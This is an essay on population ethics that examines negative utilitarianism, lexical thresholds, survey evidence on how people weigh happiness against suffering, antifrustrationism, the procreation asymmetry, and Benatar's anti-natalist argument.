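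The exchange rate *w* could vary with the intensity of the suffering. It could be 2 for a headache and 1,000 for torture. If it rose without limit as pain approached some threshold, no amount of happiness could outweigh pain at or beyond that threshold. But as long as *w* stays finite, enough happiness always outweighs the suffering.

Ord distinguishes all four from people who accept *H* − *S* but concentrate on suffering for practical reasons. Some of them believe that suffering exceeds happiness in most lives. Others only think that relieving suffering is often the more effective way to help, which Ord finds perfectly reasonable. People in either group might give to the same charities as a negative utilitarian, but they would disagree with one about a future in which happiness greatly exceeded suffering.

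### Objections to counting only suffering

Ord asks us to imagine a utopia full of love and excitement, with no suffering. Some threat is about to reduce its people to lives whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes, again without suffering. Even if you could prevent this, the suffering-only view gives you no reason to, because *S* is zero either way. The lexical view does give you a reason, since happiness breaks the tie, but even slight suffering can remove the tie. Suppose one inhabitant pricks her thumb on a rose, and the smell of the rose more than makes up for it. If the only way to prevent the pinprick is to reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes, a lexical negative utilitarian has to do it.

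These are good objections to anyone who thinks the inhabitants lose something that matters for their own sake. Gloor would deny that they lose any such thing, provided nobody in the reduced world craves anything better. Ord calls the view that happiness adds nothing to people's well-being crazy, but he gives no argument against it beyond the examples. He also writes that no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson criticises Ord's essay for making such strong claims without caveats or references to the publications that challenge them.

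*Against negative utilitarianism* (Gustafsson 2022) starts from the observation that many well-known counterexamples to negative utilitarianism have analogues that count against classical utilitarianism. Those counterexamples cannot help anyone choose between the two views. Others have less force against someone who firmly believes that suffering matters more. Gustafsson therefore looks for counterexamples that have no classical analogue.

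His definition of negative utilitarianism, on which we ought to minimise the sum total of pain, has an obvious weakness. Suppose that in one world a trillion people live in bliss apart from one pinprick each, and that another world contains only one person, who is being tortured. If the pinpricks add up to more pain than the torture, the blissful world is worse on this definition. Appealing to the greater importance of suffering can't avoid this verdict, because that priority produces it. A classical utilitarian would also add up the pinpricks, but would weigh the bliss against them.

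In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Vinding argues that classical utilitarians face analogous cases, and that theirs are worse. One unwelcome implication of *H* − *S* is that if enough people each enjoy a bite of chocolate, their pleasure makes up for someone's lifetime of torture. Both cases arise because many trivial experiences can add up to more than a terrible one. Someone who finds both cases equally unacceptable has a reason to consider thresholds.

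### Mogensen's derivation of a threshold

In Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child, locked in a cellar. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) doubts that this sympathy reflects a belief that no amount of joy could make up for the child's suffering. The people who leave do nothing for the child, so they hardly improve the outcome. More plausibly, they refuse to be complicit in a wrong. Mogensen no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country, and that the city does not profit from her misery but would be destroyed in the effort to end it.

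In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Vinding replies that the child's misery is horrific but far from the worst there is, so a defender could set the threshold at much worse suffering. He adds that asking about destroying a city brings in other wrongs and a bias towards whatever already exists, so he would rather ask whether to create the city and the child together.

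Mogensen also has an argument for a threshold that doesn't rely on such reactions. It concerns the lifetime welfare of whole people and has five premises:

- Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* at least as good as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*.
- Separability: adding the same unaffected people to two populations never changes which is better.
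- Denial of the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
- Always outweighable: however many good lives we add to a population, adding enough lives that are not worth living alongside them makes things worse overall, even if those lives are only slightly bad.

According to the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, ten billion long lives of pure agony would be better than some vast number of lives that are not quite worth living. Most people who hear this want to deny it. They also tend to doubt that any lives are valuable enough to justify accepting an unlimited number of bad ones, although Mogensen expects them to be less sure of this when the bad lives are barely bad.

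He first reduces the tortured population to a single person. Suppose one tortured life (*T*) is at least as good as some number *k* of slightly bad lives (*L*). Separability lets us add another *T* to both sides, so two *T*s are at least as good as *k* *L*s plus one *T*. It also lets us add *k* *L*s to both sides of the original comparison, so one *T* plus *k* *L*s is at least as good as 2*k* *L*s. By transitivity, two *T*s are at least as good as 2*k* *L*s. Repeating this shows that ten billion *T*s are at least as good as ten billion times *k* *L*s. But this is impossible if ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. The supposition is therefore false, and by completeness a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

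By the last premise, if we add 10²⁴ wonderful lives to any existing population, also adding some number of slightly bad lives, perhaps 10⁴⁰, would make the whole addition a change for the worse. One tortured life is worse than those 10⁴⁰ lives, so replacing them with it makes the addition worse still. It is therefore better to add nobody than to add 10²⁴ wonderful lives and one tortured one, and the same reasoning works for any number of wonderful lives.

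This lexical threshold applies to lives, not experiences. Someone who spends a week in agony and is otherwise happy may have a good life overall, and Mogensen's principle gives that week no special priority. Vinding points out that the principle also compares tortured lives only with good ones. It doesn't cover how bad murder or a violation of rights might be. Although Mogensen calls it "lexical threshold negative utilitarianism", it doesn't require utilitarianism.

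### The price of rejecting a premise

Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion, and the Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper says he finds it counterintuitive. He thinks the biggest difficulty in accepting it is that it seems to favour human extinction. Vinding criticises him for calling such implications disturbing without showing that they are. Mogensen himself is interested in what someone has to believe to avoid the conclusion.

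He cannot take seriously giving up transitivity. Rejecting separability would make the value of creating people depend on what happens in places we can't affect, as it does on the average view. Parfit objected that research into ancient Egypt should not bear on whether to have children.

Completeness is easier to give up, since two populations may not be equally good even when neither is better. But only the step that reduces the number of tortured lives to one depends on completeness. Without that step, the argument still shows that some number of tortured lives outweighs any number of wonderful ones. If that number is ten billion rather than one, the difference is slight in a large future. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people, and ten billion is a billionth of a billionth of that.

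Someone could instead accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, as classical utilitarians do. Mogensen adds nothing new on whether it is tolerable, but he suggests that his argument gives some reason to judge it less harshly. A compromise is to hold that the tortured population is neither better nor worse than the slightly bad one. If adding a bad life always makes things worse, this compromise requires abandoning completeness. It also leads to a result that is nearly as strong, which is that a future with enough tortured lives would not be better than having no future people, however many blissful lives it also contained.

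The last option is to deny that bad lives can always outweigh good ones. On a theory called lexical total utilitarianism, a life's welfare has two parts, written (*a*, *b*), where *a* measures deep goods and bads such as autonomy or meaning, and *b* measures trivial ones. To compare populations, we add up each part and compare the *b* totals only if the *a* totals are equal. Suppose, for illustration, that a splendid life is (1, 0), a slightly bad one (0, −1) and a tortured one (−5, −3). A tortured life is then worse than any number of slightly bad ones, because their *a* total is always 0. One splendid life makes up for any number of slightly bad ones, because the *a* total stays at 1. Six splendid lives make up for a tortured one, because the total is (1, −3). On this theory, the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion is false, yet enough happiness can outweigh any suffering.

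I would count this as the most attractive escape if the slightly bad lives did not matter so much in practice.

Mogensen thinks most animals may have lives that are slightly bad overall. Roughly 10,000 trillion ants are alive at any time, and a cod may leave a million offspring, almost none of which survive. If lives that short are bad overall, they are probably only slightly bad. Whether the living world as a whole is good or bad could then depend on whether enough of these lives can outweigh the best human lives.

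### A sequence of slightly milder pains

Mogensen sets aside objections to lexical views in general, because his premise, the denial of the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, is itself a lexical claim. The best known of those objections therefore counts against both his premise and his conclusion.

*Against negative utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares its title with Gustafsson's paper, gives a numerical version of the objection. It starts with a headache as bad as brutal torture, at 100,000 units of pain. Five headaches at 99,999 units would surely be worse than that one, and twenty-five at 99,998 would be worse still. If we keep taking off one unit and multiplying the number of headaches by five, we eventually reach ordinary headaches of 100 units. The number of these headaches would have about 70,000 digits, but by transitivity they are together worse than the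 torture. Since happiness can make up for ordinary headaches, enough of it can make up for the torture too. Anyone who believes in a threshold has to say that, at some step, one headache is worse than any number of headaches that are almost indistinguishable from it.

Ord's version starts with a million people in agony, moves down to a million pinpricks and then to one pinprick, and compares that with a happy year of life. He then moves from the happy year to larger and larger amounts of happiness. This gives his opponent two more steps she can reject. She can say that at some point one extra pinprick makes things infinitely worse, or that there is some small improvement that no amount of extra happiness could equal. Ord finds all three options very unintuitive, though he can imagine someone accepting one of them if they had to.

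If a million headaches just beyond the threshold are worse than any number of slightly milder ones, Mogensen's duplication argument implies that a single one is too, provided completeness, transitivity and separability hold for pains as they do for lives. Under those assumptions, the break can't be made less sharp by saying that it takes many of the worse headaches to outweigh every number of the milder ones. Without completeness, the two groups of headaches might be neither better nor worse than each other somewhere in the middle of the sequence, and then no sharp line is needed. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin would give up transitivity instead.

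Another reply is to accept the threshold and explain why it falls where it does. On a consent-based view, suffering crosses the threshold when the sufferer, at that moment, would not agree to continue it for any later benefit. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, because it marks a real change in the person. But two pains on either side of it may still feel almost the same, and it isn't clear why refusing one should make it infinitely worse than the other.

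The objection leaves its supporters with something hard to believe as well, namely that enough ordinary headaches are worse than torture. Ord replies that nobody has reliable intuitions about such numbers. We picture the suffering of a million people and of a billion in much the same way. That is a reasonable ground for distrusting the intuition about headaches, and it weakens the case for a threshold more than the case for a high *w*. (Lexical views have further trouble with risk, which is a separate matter from the sequence.)

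### What the ratio compares

A fixed ratio avoids the sequence, but Ord doubts that it makes sense. To say that a unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of happiness, we need to know when the two units are the same size. If we define them as the same size when they matter equally morally, then *w* is 1 by definition. The only other common measure he can think of is how much each contributes to a person's well-being.

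A short video by Benthamite proposes a physical measure. It compares the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of elementary particles, whose happiness counts as one unit, with the most miserable brain that could be built from the same number. This gives *w* a meaning, which answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't give us much reason to care about the number. If matter happened to be capable of far more intense pain than pleasure, a high *w* on this measure might only mean that the pain was more intense.

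In what he considers his main argument, Ord measures happiness and suffering by their effect on well-being. Suppose everybody wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, and each would be better off for it. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness (*w* = 3), the change is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so it makes the world worse even though it benefits everyone. Smaller ratios can give the same result with different numbers. At *w* = 1.5, for example, it happens with 5 units of suffering and 6 of happiness. Ord thinks it absurd that we would have to stop friends from running for a bus to the theatre when the run is worth it to them.

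The objection works only if the ratio applies to suffering and happiness within a life. Contestabile (2016), in *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian*, distinguishes ordinary weak negative utilitarianism from a "moderate" or "lifetime" version. If we add up each person's lifetime welfare, counting suffering and happiness equally, and then multiply only the negative totals by *w*, a change that benefits everyone always improves the outcome. The drawback is that agony within a good life gets no extra weight, which is also true of Mogensen's threshold.

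A lifetime ratio also resembles prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Ord suspects that this concern for the worse off is what attracts many people to negative utilitarianism. He tests this by asking whether you would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who chooses the happiness, or is even unsure, cares at least partly about who is badly off and not only about suffering.

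### The ratio that people ask for

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen and colleagues (2022) asked members of the public a version of the question. They ran nine experiments with a total of 5,776 participants, recruited online in the United States. Three bear directly on *w*.

Study 1a divided 474 participants into two groups. One group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom constantly felt as if they were falling in love, while the rest constantly felt as if they were being tortured. On average, this group said that about 76% of the people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. The other group imagined a world where everyone felt both extremes, and said on average that people would have to be happy 75% of the time. These averages amount to roughly three happy people, or three happy hours, for each unhappy one.

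Torture may be more intense than falling in love, and if so, a classical utilitarian could give the same answer. Study 1b, with 356 participants, therefore used a scale from −100 to +100 and varied whether the happiness and suffering were mild or extreme. In Study 1c, 278 participants were told that both were mild and exactly equal in intensity, and that a typical person would regard an hour of each as neutral overall.

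If a share *p* of the population is happy, the rest are unhappy, and the happiness and unhappiness are equally intense, the break-even ratio is *w* = *p*/(1 − *p*). The last column below does the same calculation for unequal intensities, counting "mild" as 1 and "extreme" as 100, in line with the scale in Study 1b. The ratios are rough because they come from average answers.

| Study | Happiness | Suffering | Required share of happy people | Implied *w* |
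|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | extreme | extreme | 72% | 2.6 |
| 1b | mild | mild | 65% | 1.8 |
| 1b | mild | extreme | 82% | 0.05 |
| 1b | extreme | mild | 62% | 160 |
| 1c | mild | mild, equally intense | 62% | 1.6 |

The answers seem to imply a modest ratio when happiness and suffering are equally intense, somewhat higher for extreme experiences, but the ratios make no sense when the intensities differ. A classical utilitarian who took the scale literally would require 99% of people to be happy if the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme, and only 1% in the opposite case. Participants said 82% and 62%. They may not have read the scale as linear, or they may have wanted a comfortable majority of happy people whatever the intensities. Either way, it would be a mistake to use a figure of 1.5 or 3 from these studies as *w* in *H* − *wS*.

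Study 1c is still the best evidence that some people give suffering extra moral weight, because it defined units of happiness and suffering by how the people in the imagined world would weigh them. Participants accepted that definition and, on average, still wanted about one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. Ord calls this combination absurd. But the average combines people who weigh the two equally with people who don't. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, as a classical utilitarian would.

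The asymmetry disappeared when Caviola and colleagues asked about adding one person to a world. In Study 2a, 157 participants used a seven-point scale on which 4 meant no change. They rated adding an extremely happy person at 5.06 and an extremely unhappy person at 3.08, almost equally far from the midpoint. Study 2b found the same symmetry with 369 participants, both for an empty world and for one of 10 billion neutral people. Perhaps people judge a change to a population differently from the population as a whole. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Stijn Bruers has only weak confidence in this result because he expects the answers to depend heavily on which populations people can choose between.

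Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In preliminary studies by the same team, people wanted more happiness when asked whether they would push a button to create the world. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that they wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. In an older pilot study described by Caviola and colleagues, 14 people considered a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused to press it, and 13 said that no number of people enjoying the pleasure would be enough. Their answers fit a lexical view, but may instead reflect the reluctance to use someone that Mogensen sees in readers of the Omelas story.

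The result most relevant to the far future may be from Study 3a, in which 789 participants compared civilisations that differed only in size. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. When the people were unhappy, participants always preferred the smaller civilisation, and more strongly as the numbers grew. Taken at face value, this would mean that adding happy people eventually stops making a civilisation better, but adding unhappy people always makes it worse. However, some participants mentioned overcrowding in their comments, even though the instructions had ruled it out.

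There is also reason not to defer to these intuitions. In Study 3d, participants tended to think that if 1,000 people were in the worst suffering imaginable, it would be better to add another 1,000 people who suffered almost as badly, apparently because this raised the average. But when asked in general terms, they said that adding unhappy people was bad.

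## What new lives and new preferences add

In the surveys described above, people on average thought that adding one very happy person improved a world about as much as adding one very unhappy person worsened it. Many philosophers deny that creating a happy person does any good, though they agree that happiness matters to people who exist or will exist anyway. If they are right, the 10²⁴ happy lives add nothing to the longtermist's sum, and nobody has to work out how much happiness outweighs a given amount of suffering.

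Some views about what new lives add rely on a theory of what makes a life go well, and others rely on a rule about adding people. The choice between these approaches matters a great deal when evaluating a future that contains both good and bad lives.

### Creating a wish in order to satisfy it

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) starts from the common assumption that only the satisfied and frustrated preferences in a world make it good or bad. He then asks whether having a satisfied preference is better than having no preference.

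In Fehige's best-known example, someone gives Kate a pill that makes her wish that the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House were red, and also paints the tree red. Kate now has one more satisfied preference, but she does not seem better off. Fehige concludes that having a satisfied preference and not having the preference are equally good. If Kate took the pill and the tree stayed green, her preference would be frustrated, which would be bad.

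Peter Singer made a similar point in 1980, in a passage that Ajantaival (2023) quotes in *Minimalist views of wellbeing*. Singer compares creating an unsatisfied preference to entering a debit in a ledger. Satisfying the preference cancels the debit but adds no credit.

In a simple version of the view, let *f* be the strength of a preference if it is frustrated, and zero if it is satisfied. The value of a world is then

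*V* = −Σ *f*,

summed over every preference that anyone has. A preference that nobody has doesn't appear in the sum, so it also contributes zero. This is the tranquilist scale again, with preferences in place of cravings.

Tranquilism and Fehige's antifrustrationism can still disagree about particular people, because a preference can be frustrated without anyone feeling it. Suppose a scientist dies believing that her life's work is safe, when a fire has already destroyed it. A tranquilist finds nothing wrong with her last days, because she never felt a craving about the work, but an antifrustrationist counts her frustrated preference as bad. An early death can also be bad on Fehige's view, because it frustrates the person's plans.

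Kate's tree is a good example for Fehige partly because she gets nothing from it. She may never see it, and a hedonist would agree that the pill did her no good. If the pill had given her a love of Schubert, followed by a lifetime of concerts, it would be much less obvious that she had gained nothing. Fehige could reply that the music relieves boredom, or that it satisfies a wish for an interesting life that Kate already had. He may be right, but the tree example shows at most that satisfying a preference does no good in itself. The conclusion that a happy life adds nothing also requires the assumption that only preferences matter.

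A stronger argument for Fehige's antifrustrationism concerns the preferences people already have. The *Suffering-Focused Ethics (SFE) FAQ* points out that ordinary preference-satisfaction theory gives us reasons to create preferences in order to satisfy them. Suppose a novelist has a wish of strength 10 to finish her book. If she finishes it, the ordinary theory scores her at +10. If she instead abandons it and takes a pill that gives her thirty trivial wishes of strength 1, all of them already satisfied, her score is −10 + 30 = +20, so on this theory she should take the pill. Antifrustrationism scores finishing the book at 0 and taking the pill at −10, so it favors finishing the book, which is surely the better verdict.

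Antifrustrationism can also put a new preference ahead of an old one. If finishing the book would leave the novelist with a wish for fame, of strength 12, that could never be satisfied, Fehige's view implies that it is better if she leaves the book unfinished. This is easier to accept because both wishes would be hers.

### A long life with one frustrated wish

The standard objection to antifrustrationism, which the philosophers Jesper Ryberg and Gustaf Arrhenius have pressed, is about how it scores whole lives.

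| Life | Value to an antifrustrationist |
|---|---|
| No life at all | 0 |
| One year, every preference satisfied | 0 |
| A hundred years, every preference satisfied | 0 |
| A hundred years, every preference satisfied except one of strength 1 | −1 |

Most people would prefer the last life to any of the others except the perfect century, yet it has the lowest score, lower even than no life.

Ajantaival (2021), in *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, replies that the comparison treats lives as if they didn't affect each other, when real lives do. Someone who lives for a hundred years can relieve a great deal of frustration in other people's lives, and this may far outweigh their own single frustrated wish. If we imagine two lives that affect nobody else, he doesn't find it absurd to prefer the perfect year, or even no life, to the imperfect century. For example, a long life spent entirely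 inside a machine that satisfies its owner's wishes solves no problem for anyone else.

The one-year life is also stranger than it looks, which helps the antifrustrationist. Whoever lives it can have no frustrated preferences only if they had no wish to go on living. Most people who imagine a one-year life probably imagine one that somebody wanted to continue.

Still, Ryberg and Arrhenius were asking how good the century is for the person who lives it. Ajantaival explains why other people might be glad of her, but largely accepts the verdict about the life itself. That may be enough for an individual, because much of what we admire in a life is what it does for others. But people's help to one another cannot make a whole civilisation valuable. If Ann's life is good because she relieves Ben's suffering, and Ben's is good because he relieves Ann's, the best result for the pair is that neither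 suffers, which scores zero. Ajantaival himself says that a causally isolated box cannot have positive value, whatever it contains. The whole human future is nearly such a box, except to the extent that future people help animals or other beings who would exist without them.

Antifrustrationism avoids what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, a well-known difficulty for the total view. If every life worth living adds value, then for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Antifrustrationism doesn't imply this, because lives barely worth living presumably contain a lot of frustration, and so adding more of them makes things worse.

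But the same arithmetic has the unattractive result that one poor life can be a better outcome than a hundred excellent ones. If an excellent life contains frustration of strength 1 and a poor one contains 50, then a world with one poor life scores −50 and a world with a hundred excellent lives scores −100. Critics have raised several problems of this kind. *Antifrustrationism*, an outdated page from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with s-risks, lists eight critical works and includes the question of how a defender could answer them.

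### Views without independent goods

Ajantaival calls such views minimalist axiologies. On these views, a better outcome is one with less of something bad, such as craving, pain, frustrated preferences or unmet needs. Nothing is good except through what it prevents or relieves. The suffering-only view is minimalist, but the lexical and fixed-ratio views are not, since they allow happiness some value of its own.

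Minimalists can also count things other than feelings and preferences. Many philosophers think that achievement, knowledge and autonomy make a life go better whether or not the person enjoys them. Ajantaival describes a version in which only the corresponding failures count. An unfinished life project, a false belief or a loss of autonomy makes a life worse, and a life that succeeds in every respect reaches zero, the top of the scale. Tranquilism left open whether such successes could make a future better than an empty one. On this view they could not, since an athlete's victory, for example, would be valuable only because losing would have been bad.

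He gives several arguments for doing without independent goods. Everyone agrees that a severe harm can outweigh a mild one, as when a doctor treats the worst injury first. The claim that a good thing can make up for a harm elsewhere goes further, and he thinks its supporters seldom defend it. He also argues that minimalists don't have to accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a world with many people in torment and a vast number of lives barely worth living is better than a world where everyone is very happy.

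This second argument helps minimalists less than it seems to. Someone who accepts a lexical threshold can also reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because the torment lies beyond the threshold, while still believing that happiness is good. Minimalism is simpler in that it needs no ratio between happiness and suffering. But minimalists still have to say how many headaches are as bad as torture, and those who recognise several kinds of harm must also compare, for example, a false belief with a broken leg.

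### How the procreation asymmetry differs

Jan Narveson discussed the procreation asymmetry in 1967, and Jeff McMahan named it in 1981. In McMahan's version, the fact that a person's life would be worse than no life is a strong moral reason not to create them, but the fact that it would be worth living is at most a weak reason to create them. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, states the asymmetry in terms of outcomes and specifies that adding a life worth living makes things neither better nor worse.

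The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* calls any view "negative" if it gives little importance to adding happy individuals, and the asymmetry would count as negative by that definition. But it treats happiness differently from minimalism. Suppose a new person's life contains 50 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, for a lifetime welfare of +40. A minimalist who counts only suffering scores her arrival at −10. A supporter of the asymmetry can agree that the happiness is good for her and more than makes up for the suffering, but denies that her existence is better than her never existing.

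Once a person exists, or is sure to exist, making her happier makes the world better, for example by raising her welfare from 40 to 45. The *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* draws this distinction when discussing children who are already alive. Many supporters of the asymmetry would say that it is good for those children's happiness to continue, because an early death would thwart their interests. It doesn't follow that creating the children and their interests made the world better.

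Narveson defended treating misery and happiness differently by appealing to complaints. A miserable child can complain that her parents created her, but if they don't create a happy child, no one exists to complain. Timothy Sprigge replied that a happy child would have a reason to be grateful, and it isn't clear why complaints should matter and gratitude should not. Parfit suggested explaining the difference with the principle that it is wrong, other things being equal, to do what would be bad for, or worse for, the people who ever live. Having a wretched child is bad for that child, whereas not having a happy child is bad for nobody who ever lives, even though existing would have been good for the child. This principle fits the asymmetry well, but someone who shares Sprigge's doubt may ask why it covers only what is bad for people and not what is good for them.

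A weaker version, which the philosopher Nils Holtug prefers, avoids the problem by counting both happy and miserable lives. On this view, preventing a life at welfare −*n* is better than creating one at +*n*, but enough happy lives can still make up for a miserable one. Critical-level views work in roughly the same way. With a critical level of 1, adding a person at +10 and another at −10 changes the value of the world by 9 − 11 = −2. Unlike the procreation asymmetry, these views also treat adding a life that is worth living but below the critical level as a loss.

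### Why neutral cannot mean equally good

Even if adding a happy person makes an outcome neither better nor worse, we can't simply count that person's life as zero when we total the outcome's value. The philosopher John Broome showed why, and Mogensen presents his argument using two possible people, Afryea and Beom-seok.

Suppose Afryea has a welfare of 5 whatever happens. Beom-seok may not exist, may exist at 5, or may exist at 6. If adding him is always exactly as good as not adding him, then a world with him at 5 is as good as a world without him, and so is a world with him at 6. The two worlds with him are then equally good. But the same people exist in both, and Beom-seok is better off at 6, so the world with him at 6 must be better.

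The simple additive view described earlier has the same defect. Because it gives no value to any life above the zero level, it does not imply that a future person would be better off with an excellent life than with one barely worth living.

Supporters of the asymmetry can avoid the contradiction by saying that the world with Beom-seok at welfare level 5 is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the world without him. They can say the same of the world with him at 6, even though it is better than the world with him at 5. Similarly, if neither a novelist nor a composer is the greater artist, that may still be true after the novelist improves slightly. This kind of neutrality covers a range of welfare levels, whereas a score of zero is a single point.

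This leads to a new difficulty, which Broome also found. It concerns three outcomes.

| Outcome | Afryea's welfare | Beom-seok's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | does not exist |
| Unequal pair | 5 | 1 |
| Equal pair | 4 | 4 |

The equal pair is better than the unequal pair because the same two people exist, their total welfare is 8 instead of 6, and they share it equally. By neutrality, the unequal pair is not worse than Afryea alone, since it only adds a life worth living. The equal pair therefore cannot be worse than Afryea alone either, because the unequal pair would then also be worse than Afryea alone.

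Yet moving from Afryea alone to the equal pair takes a unit of welfare from Afryea, which is bad, and adds Beom-seok at 4, which is supposed to be neutral. Together, these changes produce an outcome that isn't worse. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can swallow up bad things.

Neutrality can also prevent good changes from making an outcome better. Suppose that Afryea's welfare rises from 5 to 6 and that Beom-seok comes into existence at 1. Their total is 7, so this outcome is worse than one in which both are at 5, for a total of 10. By neutrality, both at 5 is not better than Afryea alone at 5. The outcome with Afryea at 6 and Beom-seok at 1 therefore cannot be better than Afryea alone at 5, even though Afryea has gained and Beom-seok has a life worth living.

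Broome rejects neutrality because he finds it so compelling that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad. Several of his critics instead reject this principle, which Johann Frick calls the decomposition principle. Broome also objects that greedy neutrality isn't what people wanted, because they hoped to be able to ignore the size of the population in most decisions. A road-safety programme saves lives, but it also adds people, because some of those it saves will have children. If those children's lives can cancel the benefit of the programme, a planner cannot ignore them.

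A longer version of the argument is more troubling for anyone who mainly wants to prevent misery. It involves two more possible people, Csaba and Dora.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba | Dora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misery | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| Replacement | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Three mild lives | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Misery and joy | 5 | −2 | 10 | – |

Neutrality conflicts with the judgment that Replacement is much better than Misery, which looks right because Replacement spares Beom-seok a life not worth living and the two new people are happy. Replacement seems exactly as good as Three mild lives, because both contain three people at the same welfare levels. Misery and joy contains the same people as Three mild lives but has a total welfare of 13 instead of 9, so it is better if we care about total welfare when the same people exist. Misery and joy is therefore also better than Replacement.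 If Replacement were better than Misery, Misery and joy would be too. But Misery and joy differs from Misery only in adding Csaba, who has a good life, so neutrality implies that it isn't better than Misery, and so neither is Replacement.

This is very hard to accept, because it means that preventing a miserable life can fail to improve the world merely because the same action creates two happy people. A supporter of the asymmetry could avoid this conclusion by rejecting the claim that Csaba's gain of 8 makes up for Beom-seok's loss of 4, or the claim that it doesn't matter which people have which lives. Those who accept both claims have a strong reason to doubt neutrality.

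### A future that mixes good lives and bad ones

Several philosophers have argued that the procreation asymmetry favours extinction. In Holtug's example, the last people on Earth can carry on the human race or have no children. If they carry on, billions of people will be born and at least a few will be miserable. Under the asymmetry, that misery counts against the future and the happiness of the others counts for nothing, so it seems better to let humanity end.

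Mogensen thinks the argument fails because it relies on the decomposition principle to infer that adding miserable lives, which is bad, together with happy lives, which is neutral, is bad overall. The case of Afryea and Beom-seok gives anyone who accepts the asymmetry an independent reason to reject that inference. He also gives a direct counterexample, which starts with Afryea alone at welfare 5. By neutrality, adding Beom-seok and Csaba, both at 1, isn't worse. Changing their welfare to −1 and 5 then lowers Beom-seok's by 2 and raises Csaba's by 4, which seems to be an improvement overall. So adding one bad life and one good one isn't worse than adding neither.

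The same method gives a general result, if we assume that a higher total is better whenever the same people exist. Suppose we add a hundred people, ninety-nine at +10 and one at −50, for a total of 940. This is better than adding the same people all at +1, which is not worse than adding nobody. Adding the mixed group is therefore not worse than adding nobody. It is not better either, because adding the same people all at +20 would be better still, and even that would only be neutral.

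Now suppose the one miserable person is at −5,000, so the total is −4,010. It would be better for the same hundred people all to be at −1, and even adding a hundred people at −1 is worse than adding nobody. Adding the mixed group is therefore worse than adding nobody. On these assumptions, the asymmetry makes a future worse than an empty one when its misery exceeds its happiness, and neither better nor worse when its happiness exceeds its misery.

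This result differs from the minimalist one, where joy has no value and so offsets none of the suffering. Under the asymmetry, happy lives can't make the future better, but they can stop it from being worse. A supporter of the asymmetry who wanted none of the suffering to be offset would have to reject the assumption about totals, perhaps by adopting a lexical threshold. If the person at −50 is being tortured, the supporter may say that no gain to the other ninety-nine makes up for it. The threshold, not the procreation asymmetry, would then make the future worse than nothing.

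This does little to help longtermists. A supporter of the asymmetry cannot say that survival is better because it adds happy lives. She might hope that other values, such as reasons to preserve humanity that are not about welfare, make survival better. But Mogensen warns that greedy neutrality may cancel out those values too, just as it cancelled out Afryea's gain from 5 to 6. Extinction might therefore not be worse, even if every future life were well worth living and there were other reasons to favor survival.

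### Benatar's argument that existence is always a harm

David Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) applies a similar asymmetry within a single life. Benatar accepts that pain is bad and pleasure is good for a person who exists. But he holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, a person who comes into existence is worse off in one way, because she has pains she would otherwise have avoided, and better off in no way, because she would not have missed the pleasures. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, and that it would be better if there were no more conscious life.

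Benatar defends his asymmetry by arguing that it explains other judgments we make. It explains why we are sad that people on a distant island are suffering, but not that an uninhabited island has no happy people. It also explains why we have a duty not to create miserable children but no duty to create happy ones. Some critics reply that if the absence of pain is good for someone who never exists, the absence of pleasure should be bad for that person. Benatar answers that they can say this without contradiction, but would then lose the asymmetry's explanation of these judgments.

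Mogensen does not dispute the asymmetry but questions what Benatar infers from it. Suppose Csaba would live for two periods, one of pure bliss worth 5 and one of mild suffering worth −1. Benatar counts the suffering as a disadvantage of existing and the bliss as no advantage, and concludes that Csaba would be better off never existing. This inference again assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is bad.

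Benatar has particular reason not to assume it. He says that we should be indifferent between never existing and a life with some pleasure and no pain. Suppose Csaba has such a life, with mild pleasure worth 1 in each period. The life with 5 and −1 seems better for him, since so much more happiness is worth a little suffering, so it can't be worse for him than never existing. If "indifferent" means that the painless life and non-existence are equally good for Csaba, the life with 5 and −1 must be better for him than never existing, which is the opposite of what Benatar set out to show.

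Benatar could answer the example by denying that happiness at one time can ever make up for pain at another. Minimalists deny this, so the example is no problem for them. But Benatar's starting point would then lose its appeal, which was that he could grant that pleasure is good for those who exist and still show that they would have been better off never existing.

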